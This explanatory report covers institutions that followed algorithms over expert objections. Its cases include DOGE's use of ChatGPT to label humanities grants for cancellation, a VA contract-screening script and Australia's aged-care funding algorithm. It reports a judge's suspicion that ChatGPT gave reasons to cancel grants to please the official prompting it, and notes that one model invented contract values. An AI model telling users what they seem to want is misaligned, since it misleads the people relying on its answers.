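# When institutions followed an algorithm or AI over the objections of human experts: the documented cases and their outcomes

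## What counts as a case, and how to tell who was right

Public bodies, courts, insurers, hospitals, companies and scientific journals use algorithms to help decide, for example, who receives a benefit, who leaves prison early and which patient a doctor sees first. This practice began before computers. In 1928 the Illinois State Board of Parole published a study by the sociologist Ernest Burgess, who listed 21 facts about each of 3,000 parolees, such as age, type of crime and number of earlier offences, and counted how many of those facts experts considered favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also gave opinions on how the parolees would do. When a psychiatrist's opinion differs from the prediction based on the count, a parole board has to choose which to follow.

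An algorithmic recommendation is a score, label, funding level or piece of text produced for use in a decision. A rule-based algorithm follows steps that people wrote in advance, such as checking income against the threshold for a tax credit. A statistical model uses past cases to set how much each factor counts. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, has learned from large amounts of text and answers written prompts. These differences affect how someone who objects to a recommendation can check it. Anyone with access to a rule can work through it by hand, and a statistical model should come with a measured accuracy on past cases. A language model may have neither a rule to work through nor a measured accuracy on the task an official gives it.

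### The elements of a case

A case counts if an institution followed an algorithm's recommendation despite a recorded objection from someone qualified in the matter, such as a treating doctor, a needs assessor or a scientist in the field, and a later event bears on who was right. The expert may have objected to the recommendation or to its use. The later event may be a court judgment, an official inquiry, a series of appeals, a patient's recovery or death, or a new test of the tool.

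This definition excludes many incidents that newspapers report as AI failures. For example, a consultancy's report full of references made up by a language model doesn't count unless someone qualified objected before the client accepted it, because otherwise there is no disagreement to assess. Overrides, in which a person decides against the system's recommendation, are also excluded because the institution followed the person. They are still useful for comparison, since they show what happens when a person makes the final decision.

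An institution can follow an algorithm without anyone comparing its answer with an expert's. A manager may make the algorithm's answer the default and ask staff to justify every departure. Rules may also forbid departures, as with the Australian aged care algorithm that assessors are not allowed to override. Under such rules, the expert's disagreement changes nothing in the file, and the only record of it may be a complaint or later testimony.

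### Correct, entitled, victorious

People who argue about these cases tend to treat three questions as one: whether the output was correct, whether the institution was entitled to rely on it, and who prevailed.

A court can decide a case without deciding whether the algorithm was correct. Suppose a pension office stops a woman's disability payment because a formula scores her as fit for work, and her doctor disagrees. A court restores the payment because the office gave no reasons, without considering whether she can work. A year later, an independent examination finds that she could have worked. The formula was correct, but the office was not entitled to act on it without giving reasons, so the doctor's side won. A plainly wrong output can also stand if a statute allows the agency to use it and the claimant gives up. Similarly, when officials cancel humanities grants based on a chatbot's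 labels, a court can rule on the officials' powers without deciding whether each label fitted its grant.

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on algorithms in criminal courts, separates three questions: how accurate a tool is, how its accuracy compares with that of unaided judges, and what effect its advice has when shown to a judge. Each needs its own answer, because a tool can predict reoffending better than chance and still do worse than the judge, and a tool that beats the judge may not improve decisions if the judge ignores its advice or follows it in the wrong cases.

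The expert may also have been considering more than the outcome the algorithm predicts. A risk score forecasts rearrest or failure to appear in court, while a sentencing judge also weighs deterrence and just punishment. A judge who jails a low-risk defendant for a grave crime has not necessarily misjudged the risk. Researchers call this the omitted payoff problem, and it means that an expert's prediction can't be reliably inferred from the decision.

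Some decisions have no correct answer against which to judge the expert or the algorithm. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) studied admissions at a selective American university, where officers balance several competing aims when choosing a class. The researchers built two statistical models from the same kinds of information, trained on slightly different historical data. The two were about equally accurate overall, yet they placed more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the score range. So even when a model performs respectably on average, an applicant's score can depend on which of two equally defensible models the university installed. This makes it hard to say what it would mean for the algorithm to be right about a particular applicant.

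### Why an institution might prefer the formula

A serious body of research supports administrators who side with a formula. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways of making a forecast from the facts of a case. A professional thinks the facts over in the clinical method, while an equation, table or computer program combines them in the mechanical method. About 20 comparisons existed at the time. Grove and Meehl (1996) later counted the results in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* and found that the mechanical method did at least as well in every one.

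One of those studies, from 1943, compared college counsellors' predictions of students' grades with those of an equation that used only an aptitude score and a high school record. The counsellors had both of these, plus further test results, an interest inventory, an eight-page form the student had filled in and a personal interview. They predicted women's grades as well as the equation did, and men's grades less well. In a 1941 study of electroshock treatment for schizophrenia, a 30-item scale correctly identified 90% of the patients who went into remission, while psychiatrists identified 52%. Many of the scale's items were the psychiatrists' own ratings, so their observations were useful, but the scale combined them better than the psychiatrists did.

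Grove and four colleagues later pooled 136 studies of predictions about health and human behaviour, and published the full analysis in 2000. By Grove and Meehl's count, 64 studies favoured the mechanical method, 64 came out about even and 8 favoured the professional. To count as a win, a method needed a margin equivalent to a 60% hit rate against 50%. In most of the studies the professional had more information than the formula used, and never had less. Training and experience made little difference. The 8 exceptions had nothing obvious in common, although the researchers had hoped to find the fields in which professionals excel.

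Grove and Meehl write as advocates and are scathing about clinicians who resist, but a separate 2006 meta-analysis also favours statistical methods. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, reports that 52% of its 48 predictions favoured statistical methods, 38% showed comparable results and 10% favoured clinical judgment.

Recht argues that statistical rules beat experts so regularly because, once everyone agrees to score predictions by their average, the rule wins almost by definition. Suppose 100 parolees look identical on paper, and 70 of them will stay out of trouble. A rule that predicts success for all of them is right 70 times, and no method that uses only the paper record can do better. If an expert with no further useful information picks out 30 of the 100 as likely failures, the expert will on average be right about 49 of the successes and 9 of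 the failures. That makes 58 correct predictions, 12 fewer than the rule, because the expert tried to treat people as individuals.

Recht says the argument holds only if there is a short list of possible outcomes, the data are machine-readable, and the future resembles the past. The argument is also about the best available rule, and the product an agency has bought may be much worse. An agency that has never measured its tool's accuracy cannot cite Meehl's findings to defend it. Grove and Meehl consider whether a formula from one clinic may fail in another. They expect it to lose some accuracy, but seldom enough for clinicians to do better, and they point out that this is easy to check by tallying hits and misses over a few hundred cases. Such a check is a form of external validation, which means testing a model on data from a place or period that its developer did not use.

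Average accuracy can also hide a choice between kinds of error. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that if fewer than 5% of defendants reoffend, a model that never predicts reoffending is right more than 95% of the time but useless. The main evidence against Meehl's tradition comes from medicine, and it involves the same trade-off. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) found that such rules, which turn symptoms and test results into a likely diagnosis, were rarely superior to doctors' judgment in the limited studies then available. No rule in any comparison both missed fewer cases of disease and cleared more of the people tested. Whether the rule or the doctor did better therefore depends on how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one missed diagnosis.

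### The broken leg

Meehl himself gave the standard example of when to overrule an equation. An equation predicts, with a probability of 0.84, that a certain professor will go to the cinema on Friday night. Then someone learns that he broke his thigh bone a few days ago and is immobile in a hip cast. The observer should overrule the equation because he knows a decisive fact of a kind too rare for the equation's builder to have included.

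Most experts who object to an algorithm believe they have a "broken leg" case, in which they know a decisive fact that the formula leaves out. Grove and Meehl doubt it. When professional and formula agree, they are right or wrong together, so only their disagreements can separate their records. If professionals were usually right when they disagreed with the formula, they would be more accurate overall, but the studies show that they are not. So on average, overriding the formula does not improve accuracy. People believe otherwise because they remember the time they would have corrected a mistake by the formula and forget the times they would have overruled a correct answer.

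The cinema example is also unusually clear-cut, because anyone can see a hip cast and everyone knows how it limits a person's mobility. A parole board member who senses that a prisoner has changed can't verify that as reliably, and its link to the outcome isn't known.

Grove and Meehl also concede that professionals disagree with the formula for different reasons, a point people tend to leave out when citing them. Some disagreements rest on a real broken leg, while others arise because the professional weighs the ordinary facts inconsistently from one day to the next. The second kind may be so common that it outweighs the first in the totals. If so, talking professionals out of their broken-leg exceptions alone could lower their success rate, because the inconsistency would remain. Grove and Meehl advise a high threshold for departing from the formula, and in 1996 they knew of no study that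 had examined the question.

### The arithmetic of a disagreement

An example shows how much can be inferred about who was right from a disagreement alone. Suppose an AI system and an expert answer the same yes/no question in 1,000 cases. The AI is right in 90% of them and the expert in 85%, and their errors are independent, meaning that the expert is no more likely to be wrong in cases the AI gets wrong than in any others. Both are right in 765 cases (0.90 × 0.85 × 1,000) and both are wrong in 15 (0.10 × 0.15 × 1,000). They disagree in the remaining 220. Because the question has only two answers, exactly one of them is right in each of these cases, the AI in 135 and the expert in 85.

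Always following the AI would therefore be a sensible policy, but the institution would still overrule a correct expert 85 times. The AI would be right in about 61% of disagreements, far below its overall accuracy of 90%, because most of its correct answers come in cases where nobody objected.

Independence is a strong assumption, because two parties who read the same file tend to get the same cases wrong. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compared committees of three people with AI models on judgments about AI safety and measured how strongly their errors were associated, on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 means identical errors. The figure was 0.41 between people and a model, and 0.60 between two different models. The table below keeps the accuracies from the worked example fixed and varies only how much the errors overlap.

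| Overlap of errors | Both right | Only AI right | Only expert right | Both wrong | AI's share of disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None shared | 750 | 150 | 100 | 0 | 60% |
| Independent | 765 | 135 | 85 | 15 | 61% |
| Correlation of 0.41 | 809 | 91 | 41 | 59 | 69% |
| Expert shares every AI error | 850 | 50 | 0 | 100 | 100% |

The AI leads by 50 cases in every row because the two accuracies fix that difference, but the number of disagreements varies. If the AI errs in a share *a* of cases, the expert in a share *e*, and both together in a share *w*, the AI is right in (*e* − *w*) / (*a* + *e* − 2*w*) of their disagreements. As *w* grows, the less accurate party is right in a smaller share of disagreements, and as *w* shrinks, in a larger share. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) shows that when the errors of person and machine are negatively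 correlated, so that each tends to be right where the other fails, a decision maker can combine the two in ways that guarantee better expected results.

Real counts look much like the table, though with lower accuracies. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) compared two language models, further trained for the task and working as a pair, with the majority vote of 48 experts on 89 pitches for management research. Only the models were right on 32 pitches and only the experts on 13, so the models were right in 71% of the cases where exactly one side was. Both were wrong on another 20 pitches.

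Whether people or the AI are right more often depends on the subject. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that on most of its question sets, cases where only the AI was right far outnumbered cases where only the people were right. Some sets had as few as 5 cases of the second kind. In the AI safety comparison, overall accuracy was nearly equal, at 62.5% for the committees and 65.3% for the AI. People corrected the AI relatively often on deceptive alignment, where a system hides its real aims from its developers, while the AI corrected people more on bias and fairness. Overall accuracy can therefore mislead an institution about the specific kind of question in dispute.

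Private information changes the calculation more than correlation does. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) points out that experts often know things that are absent from the data an algorithm receives; in medicine, a predictive algorithm typically receives only the structured entries in a patient's electronic record. Suppose that in 30 of the 220 disagreements, the expert cites a specific fact missing from the AI's data and is right every time. In the other 190, the expert only interprets the same data differently and is right 55 times. An institution that always follows the AI gets 900 of the 1,000 cases right, while one that overrides the AI only in those 30 cases gets 930.

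To do that, somebody has to ask experts why they disagree and check their answers. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi caution that judges see things no risk score includes, such as remorse or a gang tattoo, but also pick up noise, such as a defendant's demeanour or their own fatigue. Judges can find it hard to tell the two apart.

### What outcomes leave hidden

Later events often cannot show who was right, because the decision itself determines which outcomes anyone can observe. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. A court, for example, learns whether a defendant reoffends only if it releases him. If it detains him on an algorithm's recommendation, against the advice of an expert who favoured release, nobody finds out what he would have done. A court that always sides with its algorithm therefore gets evidence only on the disputes in which the algorithm recommended release.

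The records of released defendants can't fully show how similar defendants who were jailed would have behaved if released, because judges may have jailed them for reasons that aren't in the records. Researchers can partly correct for this by studying courts that assign cases at random to strict and lenient judges, because a lenient judge releases some people whom a strict one would have jailed.

Appeals offer another check, but it is easy to misread the reversal rate, which is the share of reviewed or appealed decisions that the reviewer changes. If an agency refuses 1,000 claims on an algorithm's advice, 50 people appeal and 40 succeed, the reversal rate is 80%. But reviewers have changed only 4% of the refusals and have not examined the other 950. Those who appealed may have had the best cases, which would make 80% far too high an estimate of the share of all refusals that were wrong. Or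 many people with equally good cases may have been too ill or discouraged to appeal. A reversal can also rest on a document that arrived late, so the first decision may have been reasonable given what the agency had at the time.

Human review is even weaker evidence if the reviewer has already seen the machine's answer. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it. It can lead some experts to accept an output they would have disputed had they judged the case alone, so a second opinion that confirms the output may add little independent evidence. It is unclear how common this bias is among professionals. In the admissions study, Lee and colleagues randomly varied which model's score officers saw across 19,545 applications, and a more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi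 likewise find no sign in the available studies that judges rely too heavily on risk scores. Both findings come from settings in which professionals made the final decision.

The last distortion is that disputes are more likely to become public when the expert was right. If a hospital follows a correct algorithm over a doctor's objection, the patient has nothing to sue over, and no reporter will write about her. A person harmed by a wrong output that an expert had warned against has grounds to complain, an expert who can testify, and a story that reporters may cover. Suppose that 40 of the 85 disagreements in which the expert was right reach a court or a newspaper, and 10 of the 135 in which the AI was right. The AI would then be wrong in four out of five public disputes, although it was right in about three out of five disagreements overall. The people affected by the 40 wrong decisions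 still have the same claim to a remedy. But court cases and press reports cannot show how often experts are right when they object. Measuring that requires data collected without knowing how each dispute would end.

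## Court records: chatbot labels used to cancel grants, contracts and books

Lawsuits can show in detail how an institution used an algorithm, because a judge can order officials to hand over emails and spreadsheets and to answer questions under oath. Evidence obtained this way showed the public how officials chose to cancel more than 1,400 humanities grants, worth over $100 million, in the first days of April 2025. The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a US federal agency that funds scholarship, museum projects and archives, had awarded the grants. Two officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting office that President Trump created in January 2025, chose which ones to cancel and used ChatGPT for part of the work.

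On 7 May 2026 Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in New York, ruled the cancellations unlawful. Her *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) reconstructs the process from the officials' messages, spreadsheets and testimony.

### From peer review to a yes-or-no prompt

An NEH application normally goes to a panel of peer reviewers, then to staff, then to the National Council on the Humanities, a body of 26 private citizens who sit with the chairperson. With narrow exceptions, the chairperson can't approve or refuse an application before receiving the Council's recommendation. Adam Wolfson, who had worked at the agency for about two decades, testified that chairs followed the Council more than 90% of the time. He could remember only "a couple" of cancelled grants, and the examples he recalled involved grantees who had broken the terms of their grants.

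In January 2025 Trump ordered agencies to end their diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes and grants as far as the law allowed. DEI refers to efforts to include groups that institutions have historically shut out. Similar orders covered "environmental justice" and "gender ideology". Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) reviewed the grants awarded since January 2021 and rated each one high, medium, low or not applicable.

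The DOGE officials, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, first met the agency's leaders on 12 March. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government, administered grants or judged humanities projects. Fox had already used a simple rule-based algorithm, a keyword search, to find grant descriptions containing terms such as "tribal", "gay", "equality" and "melting pot". He had sorted the results under the headings "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". On 13 March Wolfson sent the two men the staff ratings.

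Fox then looked for more grants to cancel among those that staff had rated not applicable. He gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant from the spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to begin with "Yes" or "No" and explain its answer in fewer than 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI, and he testified that he didn't know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh opened the grant applications.

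The prompt's question, whether something related "at all" to DEI, was much broader than Trump's order. Trump had told agencies to identify organisations that had received money "to provide or advance" DEI programmes, services or activities. A history of racial violence relates to race, and so perhaps to DEI, but it does not provide a diversity programme to anyone. Even an accurate answer to the prompt would therefore have settled little about whether the order applied.

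ChatGPT's explanations went into a spreadsheet column headed "DEI Rationale". These are some of the projects that received a "Yes".

| Project | Reason in the spreadsheet, in short |
|---|---|
| An anthology of Holocaust fiction by Jewish writers from the Soviet Union | Explores Jewish writers' engagement with the Holocaust, with themes of memory and resilience |
| Repairs to Albany's oldest surviving building from the Dutch colonial period | Celebrates Dutch colonial architecture and culture |
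| A scholarly edition of the surviving inscribed laws of classical Rome | Adds to the understanding of Roman history and law |
| Digital copies of Boston Pops concert broadcasts from 1958 to 1979 | Shares valuable cultural heritage |
| A history of how the plastics industry influenced city building and waste codes | Shows the industry's influence on municipal officials |
| A method for digitising flap books, which have movable paper parts | Fills a gap in digitisation, which promotes inclusivity |

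A broad reading of "relate at all" could justify the answer about the Holocaust anthology, but it is hard to think of a definition of DEI that covers Roman inscriptions. The answers were also inconsistent. A discussion series on Chinese American veterans received a "Yes", while a programme in which veterans and other West Texans would discuss war literature received a "No" because it "focuses on veterans".

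McMahon thought ChatGPT had probably inferred from Fox's repeated requests that he wanted reasons to cancel grants, and had supplied them to please him, but she did not rely on this explanation. Someone could test it by giving the model the same descriptions with a written definition and neutral wording, and counting how many answers change.

### The acting chairman's objection

Whenever ChatGPT answered "Yes" about a grant that staff had rated not applicable, it contradicted an opinion already in the agency's files from people who knew the programme. Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman, objected more directly on 1 April. He wrote to Fox that where the "DEI Rationale" showed no DEI component, there was no justification for cancelling the grant, and Fox should let it continue.

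McDonald objected, on the agency's behalf, to particular rationales that made no sense to him. He did not know that ChatGPT had written them, so distrust of AI can't explain his objection. He also wasn't defending the previous administration's programme. He was helping to carry out the agency's new direction, and he testified that he understood the aim to be a "clean slate", starting with the open grants from the Biden years.

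Lawyers later showed him examples while he was under oath. He said he saw no DEI in a project to digitise African-American newspapers from California, or in a Catholic university centre's teaching programme about the Holocaust. He also disagreed with the label on a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black people in the years after the American Civil War. He thought the entry on flap books mischaracterised the grant. He added that AI was not an appropriate tool for choosing grants to terminate.

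Fox and Cavanaugh had rejected McDonald's recommendation, as Cavanaugh confirmed in his testimony. McDonald had half expected this, since his 1 April email also told Fox that "it's your decision" whether to keep funding the projects. DOGE staff wrote the termination letters, typed McDonald's signature on them and sent them from an address outside the agency's official channels.

The parties disagreed about how much ChatGPT's answers had mattered. Government lawyers argued that Fox had used the tool only to bring out the context of each grant, and Fox called the answers an "intermediary step". McMahon replied that neither Fox nor the lawyers could name a grant he had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT's reason. But Fox also defended the labels when lawyers questioned him, agreeing that the Colfax documentary was DEI because it was "focused on a singular race". He may well have reached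 the same answer on grants like that one without ChatGPT.

The totals suggest that a "Yes" from ChatGPT was enough to end a grant, but that most grants with a "No" were cancelled too. DOGE's cancellation lists held about 1,477 grants, and only about 40 from the Biden years survived. By McMahon's count, 1,057 of the cancelled grants carried a DEI label, and Cavanaugh testified that no grant related to DEI could go on the "keep" list. The other 420 or so cancelled grants had no such label, so DOGE cancelled about 91% of the roughly 460 grants without one. Most of the grants that ChatGPT labelled would therefore probably have ended anyway. Its answers gave DOGE a stated reason for cancelling them, but perhaps changed the outcome for only a small number.

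### Why the judge ruled against the government

McMahon ruled for the grantees on grounds of lack of authority, free speech and equal protection. None of these required her to find that ChatGPT had mislabelled any grant.

The judge found that DOGE had no authority to cancel the grants. Congress gave control of NEH grants to the chairperson, acting with the Council's advice, and specified what may happen to a grantee who fails to do the work. It gave DOGE no role. The president's orders could not give DOGE the power either, because a president can't hand out powers that neither Congress nor the Constitution provides. The orders themselves told DOGE's teams to advise agency heads, and the government's lawyers had told the Supreme Court in another case that DOGE's authority was "purely advisory".

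The government argued that McDonald had made the decision, and McDonald testified that he "was the final decider". McMahon weighed that against his email, the rejected recommendation and his inability to explain why some grants had survived and others hadn't. She concluded that DOGE had made the decision and McDonald had lent his name to it. Her reasoning on this ground would apply equally if Fox had read every application himself without using ChatGPT.

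The free speech ruling depends on whose speech the grants fund. A government may promote its own message, and Congress may decline to fund an activity. But when a programme supports private expression, officials may not withdraw the money because they dislike a viewpoint. McMahon treated the work as private speech because NEH grantees can hold the copyright in it and the agency's terms require a notice that the views expressed are not necessarily the agency's. She treated DEI as the viewpoint that excluding historically disadvantaged groups is undesirable.

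This ground depended on the viewpoint that officials believed a project expressed, so the wrong labels were no defence for the government. If DOGE cancelled the Boston Pops grant because it believed the project promoted DEI, the cancellation was viewpoint discrimination even though the project did not promote DEI. McMahon also found that DOGE had penalised grants for their association with the Biden administration, which covers the cancelled grants that had no DEI label.

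Equal protection limits how officials may classify people and projects. To classify by race, ethnicity, national origin or religion, the government must show a compelling purpose and a method narrowly tailored to it. The test for classifications by sex and sexual orientation is somewhat less strict. Fox's keyword list named several such groups. McMahon found hundreds of entries in which ChatGPT's stated reason was simply that a project concerned a particular race, sex or other protected group. Fox testified that he had done nothing to stop the tool from discriminating by race.

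Government lawyers denied that DOGE had classified grants by protected traits. They argued that the court should therefore ask only whether the cancellations were rationally linked to a legitimate aim, such as rewarding merit, cutting waste or following the priorities of an elected president. McMahon found that the evidence contradicted the denial. She added that the cancellations would fail the easier test too, because nobody at DOGE had compared the merits of any grants, and a project's subject does not show whether it wastes money. She cited the two veterans' programmes as one example.

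The lawyers also argued that ChatGPT, not the government, was responsible for any sorting by viewpoint. McMahon rejected this because DOGE had picked the tool, written the question and set the criterion, and Fox had copied the explanations word for word into the lists of grants to cancel. "ChatGPT was the Government's chosen instrument," she wrote, and she compared the argument to a lawyer blaming software for invented citations in a court filing. On this reasoning, an agency that adopts a model's classifications in an official decision is as responsible for them as if its own staff had written them. She did not hold that using a language model to review grants is unlawful in itself.

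### The government's stronger arguments, and the money

The defence had a stronger argument in the federal rules, which allow an agency to end a grant that no longer serves its priorities. A new administration is entitled to new priorities, and McMahon accepted that officials could favour different projects in future rounds. But she held that the rules allow terminations only "to the extent authorized by law", which excludes those made for unconstitutional reasons and gives DOGE no power.

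The argument with the most support elsewhere was about which court should hear the case. Claims for money under a government contract generally belong in the Court of Federal Claims. In 2025 the Supreme Court issued two emergency orders that sided, at least in part, with the government over cancelled grants. In the second, the justice with the deciding vote thought that a district court probably could not hear challenges to the terminations themselves. McMahon found this case different from both because the grantees relied on the Constitution and the limits of DOGE's powers, and were asking her to set aside a decision rather than order payment. Other judges could disagree with that distinction.

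McMahon's basis for jurisdiction also limited what the grantees could win. Feldesman's *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the court ordered the agency to reinstate the grants and barred the government from moving the money elsewhere. The judgment did not itself order payment, and McMahon noted that grantees might need to sue separately in the Court of Federal Claims to get such an order. The American Council of Learned Societies, one of the plaintiffs, said in *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding* (2026) that it would "continue to press for the full restoration". Several of the scholars had taken leave from teaching because their grants required it.

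### What the ruling leaves open

The ruling contains no error rate for ChatGPT's labels. The government had argued that the grantees could not sue as a group, because a court would need to check whether each grant's label was right. McMahon agreed that many labels were wrong but said, "It did not matter whether the characterization was correct." Once a grant had the label, DOGE marked it for cancellation, and all the grantees shared that injury.

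Her examples can't be used to calculate an error rate, because she chose them to illustrate legal points, and the plaintiffs' lawyers chose which entries to show McDonald. The rate would also depend on the definition of DEI, which Fox never wrote. The label on the Holocaust anthology might be right if DEI includes any work about a minority, but would be wrong if it means running a diversity programme. A fair test would define DEI first, then have people who know the field classify a random sample of the grants, including some that ChatGPT had marked "No", without seeing its answers.

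McMahon also left undecided the claim that bears most directly on how agencies use models. It arose under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets federal courts set aside agency actions that are "arbitrary and capricious". Under the leading case, the Supreme Court's 1983 *State Farm* decision on car safety rules, an agency must examine the relevant data, consider every important aspect of the problem and give a satisfactory explanation for its action. Judges look at the reasons and materials that officials relied on at the time and disregard justifications that lawyers think of later.

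An agency that relies on a model's output therefore has to explain what the output measures and why that bears on the legal question, and it has to address serious contrary evidence. In *Columbia Falls Aluminum v. EPA* (1998), a federal appeals court struck down a waste treatment standard because the Environmental Protection Agency kept using a laboratory test that it knew poorly predicted what leached out of the waste. The NEH cancellations look weak under these requirements because the criterion had no definition, ChatGPT received only short descriptions, and nobody gave a reasoned response to the staff ratings or McDonald's email.

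An agency with an accurate model can lose under this kind of review if, like the pension office, it gives no reasons for its decision. An agency that reports its model's error rate and explains why the errors are tolerable may win, even against a claimant whose case the model got wrong.

The evidence rules for this review greatly affected the NEH case, even though McMahon never ruled on the claim itself. The government at first gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned AI tools. In December 2025 McMahon held that this record was incomplete and ordered the government to complete it. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents, including the first evidence of the keyword searches and the use of ChatGPT. Without that order, the grantees might have had only a form letter bearing McDonald's name to argue about.

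She did not rule on the claim because the grantees had already won everything it could have brought them, and because the Supreme Court's emergency orders cast doubt on whether a district court may hear such claims when grant money is at stake. The claim faces another obstacle, since the Act applies only to an "agency" and courts have not settled whether DOGE is one. If it isn't, an administration could avoid ordinary review of a model-driven decision by having an outside team make it.

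### Veterans' contracts and library books

DOGE used a similar method at the Department of Veterans Affairs. ProPublica reported in June 2025 that a DOGE software engineer, Sahil Lavingia, had written a script that sent contracts to a language model and marked those the model classified as dispensable as "munchable". This script was separate from the department's tool for benefits claims. It sent the model only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract, and the model sometimes output fabricated contract values. About 1,100 contracts were listed at $34 million each, although some were worth only thousands of dollars.

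The script marked more than 2,000 contracts. ProPublica found that the department had since cancelled at least two dozen of them, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research. Specialists in AI and government purchasing who examined the code for ProPublica called the approach badly flawed. Lavingia acknowledged mistakes and said he would never recommend running his code and simply following its output.

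In its defence, the department said its own staff had reviewed the contracts before any decision. If they did so independently, the script only suggested where to look, and the staff are responsible for any bad cancellation. If they mostly accepted the script's marks, the case resembles the NEH one. The judge in the NEH case could use sworn testimony and the spreadsheets to choose between two such accounts, but ProPublica's list of cancelled contracts can't show how closely anyone read them.

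In 2023 Iowa passed a law telling schools to remove library books that describe or depict a sex act. Bridgette Exman, an assistant superintendent in the Mason City district, said it was not feasible for staff to read every book. The district listed books that people often challenge for sexual content and asked ChatGPT whether each contained a description or depiction of a sex act. It then took 19 books off the shelves, including Toni Morrison's *Beloved* and Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*.

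The Iowa question was better than Fox's because it came from the wording of the law and a person could check the answer by reading the book. But ChatGPT was answering from what it had learned in training, without the book's text. When the magazine *Popular Science* asked it about the same 19 titles in slightly different words, it put only four in the category of explicit or sexual content. This shows that the result could depend on how an administrator phrased the question, but because the two questions differed, it doesn't prove that the other 15 removals were mistakes under the law. By then the district had narrowed the problem to a short list of books, and its librarians could have read the disputed ones before removing them.

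## Official investigations: Australia's aged care algorithm that assessors may not override

An ombudsman or a parliamentary committee can examine an algorithm without a lawsuit, and can consider whether officials acted sensibly as well as lawfully. In Australia, both have examined Support at Home, a federal programme that pays for services such as cleaning and meal preparation so that older people can stay out of nursing homes. Since the programme began on 1 November 2025, an algorithm has set each person's level of funding. The assessor who interviews the person can't change that level, even if the assessor thinks it is clinically wrong.

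On 26 October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, whose office investigates complaints about federal agencies, found that the health department had administered the system unreasonably. He did not examine whether the algorithm's results were clinically accurate or estimate how often they were wrong, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). There is therefore good evidence about what officials did, but much less about whether the algorithm or the assessors who disagreed with it were right.

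### From interview to funding level

The Integrated Assessment Tool is a digital questionnaire. An assessor interviews the older person and records answers about physical, cognitive and social needs, using whichever of 11 established clinical scales apply. Two algorithms then process the answers. One assigns the person a funding level or classifies them as ineligible for ongoing help, and the other sets their priority in the queue. An assessment delegate, an official with legal authority to approve services, issues the decision. The assessor and the older person also write a support plan, which must fit the result.

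The programme has eight funding levels, from A$10,731 a year at level 1 to A$78,106 at level 8. An error of one level changes a person's funding by A$5,300 to A$20,000 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. Priority also matters, because more than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help on 30 June 2026, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. The Ombudsman's report includes a complaint from a family whose mother has a progressive neurological disease. SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* reports that she faced a wait of ten to eleven months despite considerable needs.

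Papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released under freedom of information law describe three layers in the algorithm's funding calculation: what the person can do, how well existing help meets their needs, and "compounding factors", which make one person's care more complicated than that of others with similar abilities and help. Two widowers might have the same abilities, with neither able to shower or cook unaided. If one lives with a daughter who helps him every day, the layer on existing help should distinguish them. If both live alone and one has a further condition that complicates his care, only the compounding factors can distinguish them.

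The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* describes the tool's algorithm as "rules-based". That description fits the layers on ability and existing help, which the Aged Care Rules 2025 set out. But an internal email from October 2025 describes the compounding factors as regression equations, which the Rules leave out. A regression equation multiplies each factor by a weight estimated from past cases and adds up the results. The algorithm is therefore a set of fixed rules with a statistical model as its last layer, not a language model.

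The official who wrote that email also called the algorithm "not a black box model" and thought that independent experts could examine it. The official was responding to the royal commission on Robodebt, an automated scheme that had miscalculated welfare debts, which had recommended that agencies make their algorithms available for such checks. Almost a year later, on 6 October 2026, the department published information about the funding algorithm. Anderson welcomed this, but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use the material to reproduce a person's result, and that without more transparency the tool was a "technological black box". The two descriptions are compatible. Anyone who has the weights can easily check a regression equation, but for the programme's first eleven months the public had only the part of the calculation set out in the Rules.

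Assessors' free-text notes may not count at all. At a Senate hearing, the independent senator David Pocock asked officials what the assessors were for if they couldn't override the algorithm and their qualitative input wasn't taken into account (The Medical Republic, *What are human assessors good for*). An assessor might note that a man hides his falls from his family, or that the daughter who looks after him is about to move abroad. Either fact could be a broken leg in Meehl's sense, but it can't affect the funding level if no coded answer captures it.

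### What the 2023 trial tested

The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's main evidence for the algorithm is that it rests on data from more than 22,000 assessments, carried out in a three-month pilot that began in April 2023. The department used the data to develop the classification system and hired a consultancy, Taylor Fry, to review the data. Taylor Fry's report, which the department has released, supports much less than the department's later use of the 22,000 figure suggests.

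Taylor Fry reviewed the quality of the data and did not analyse the model the department was building from them. It mainly considered whether the data could support a classification that would operate alongside human funding decisions in 2024–25. Its scope did not include whether the system would work well enough to remove the human decision-maker. Taylor Fry called the possibility of a human making the final decision an important consideration in its review and a limitation of its opinion. It advised that a system intended to set funding should first run for a period without affecting anyone's funding, and urged the department to validate the data further before acting.

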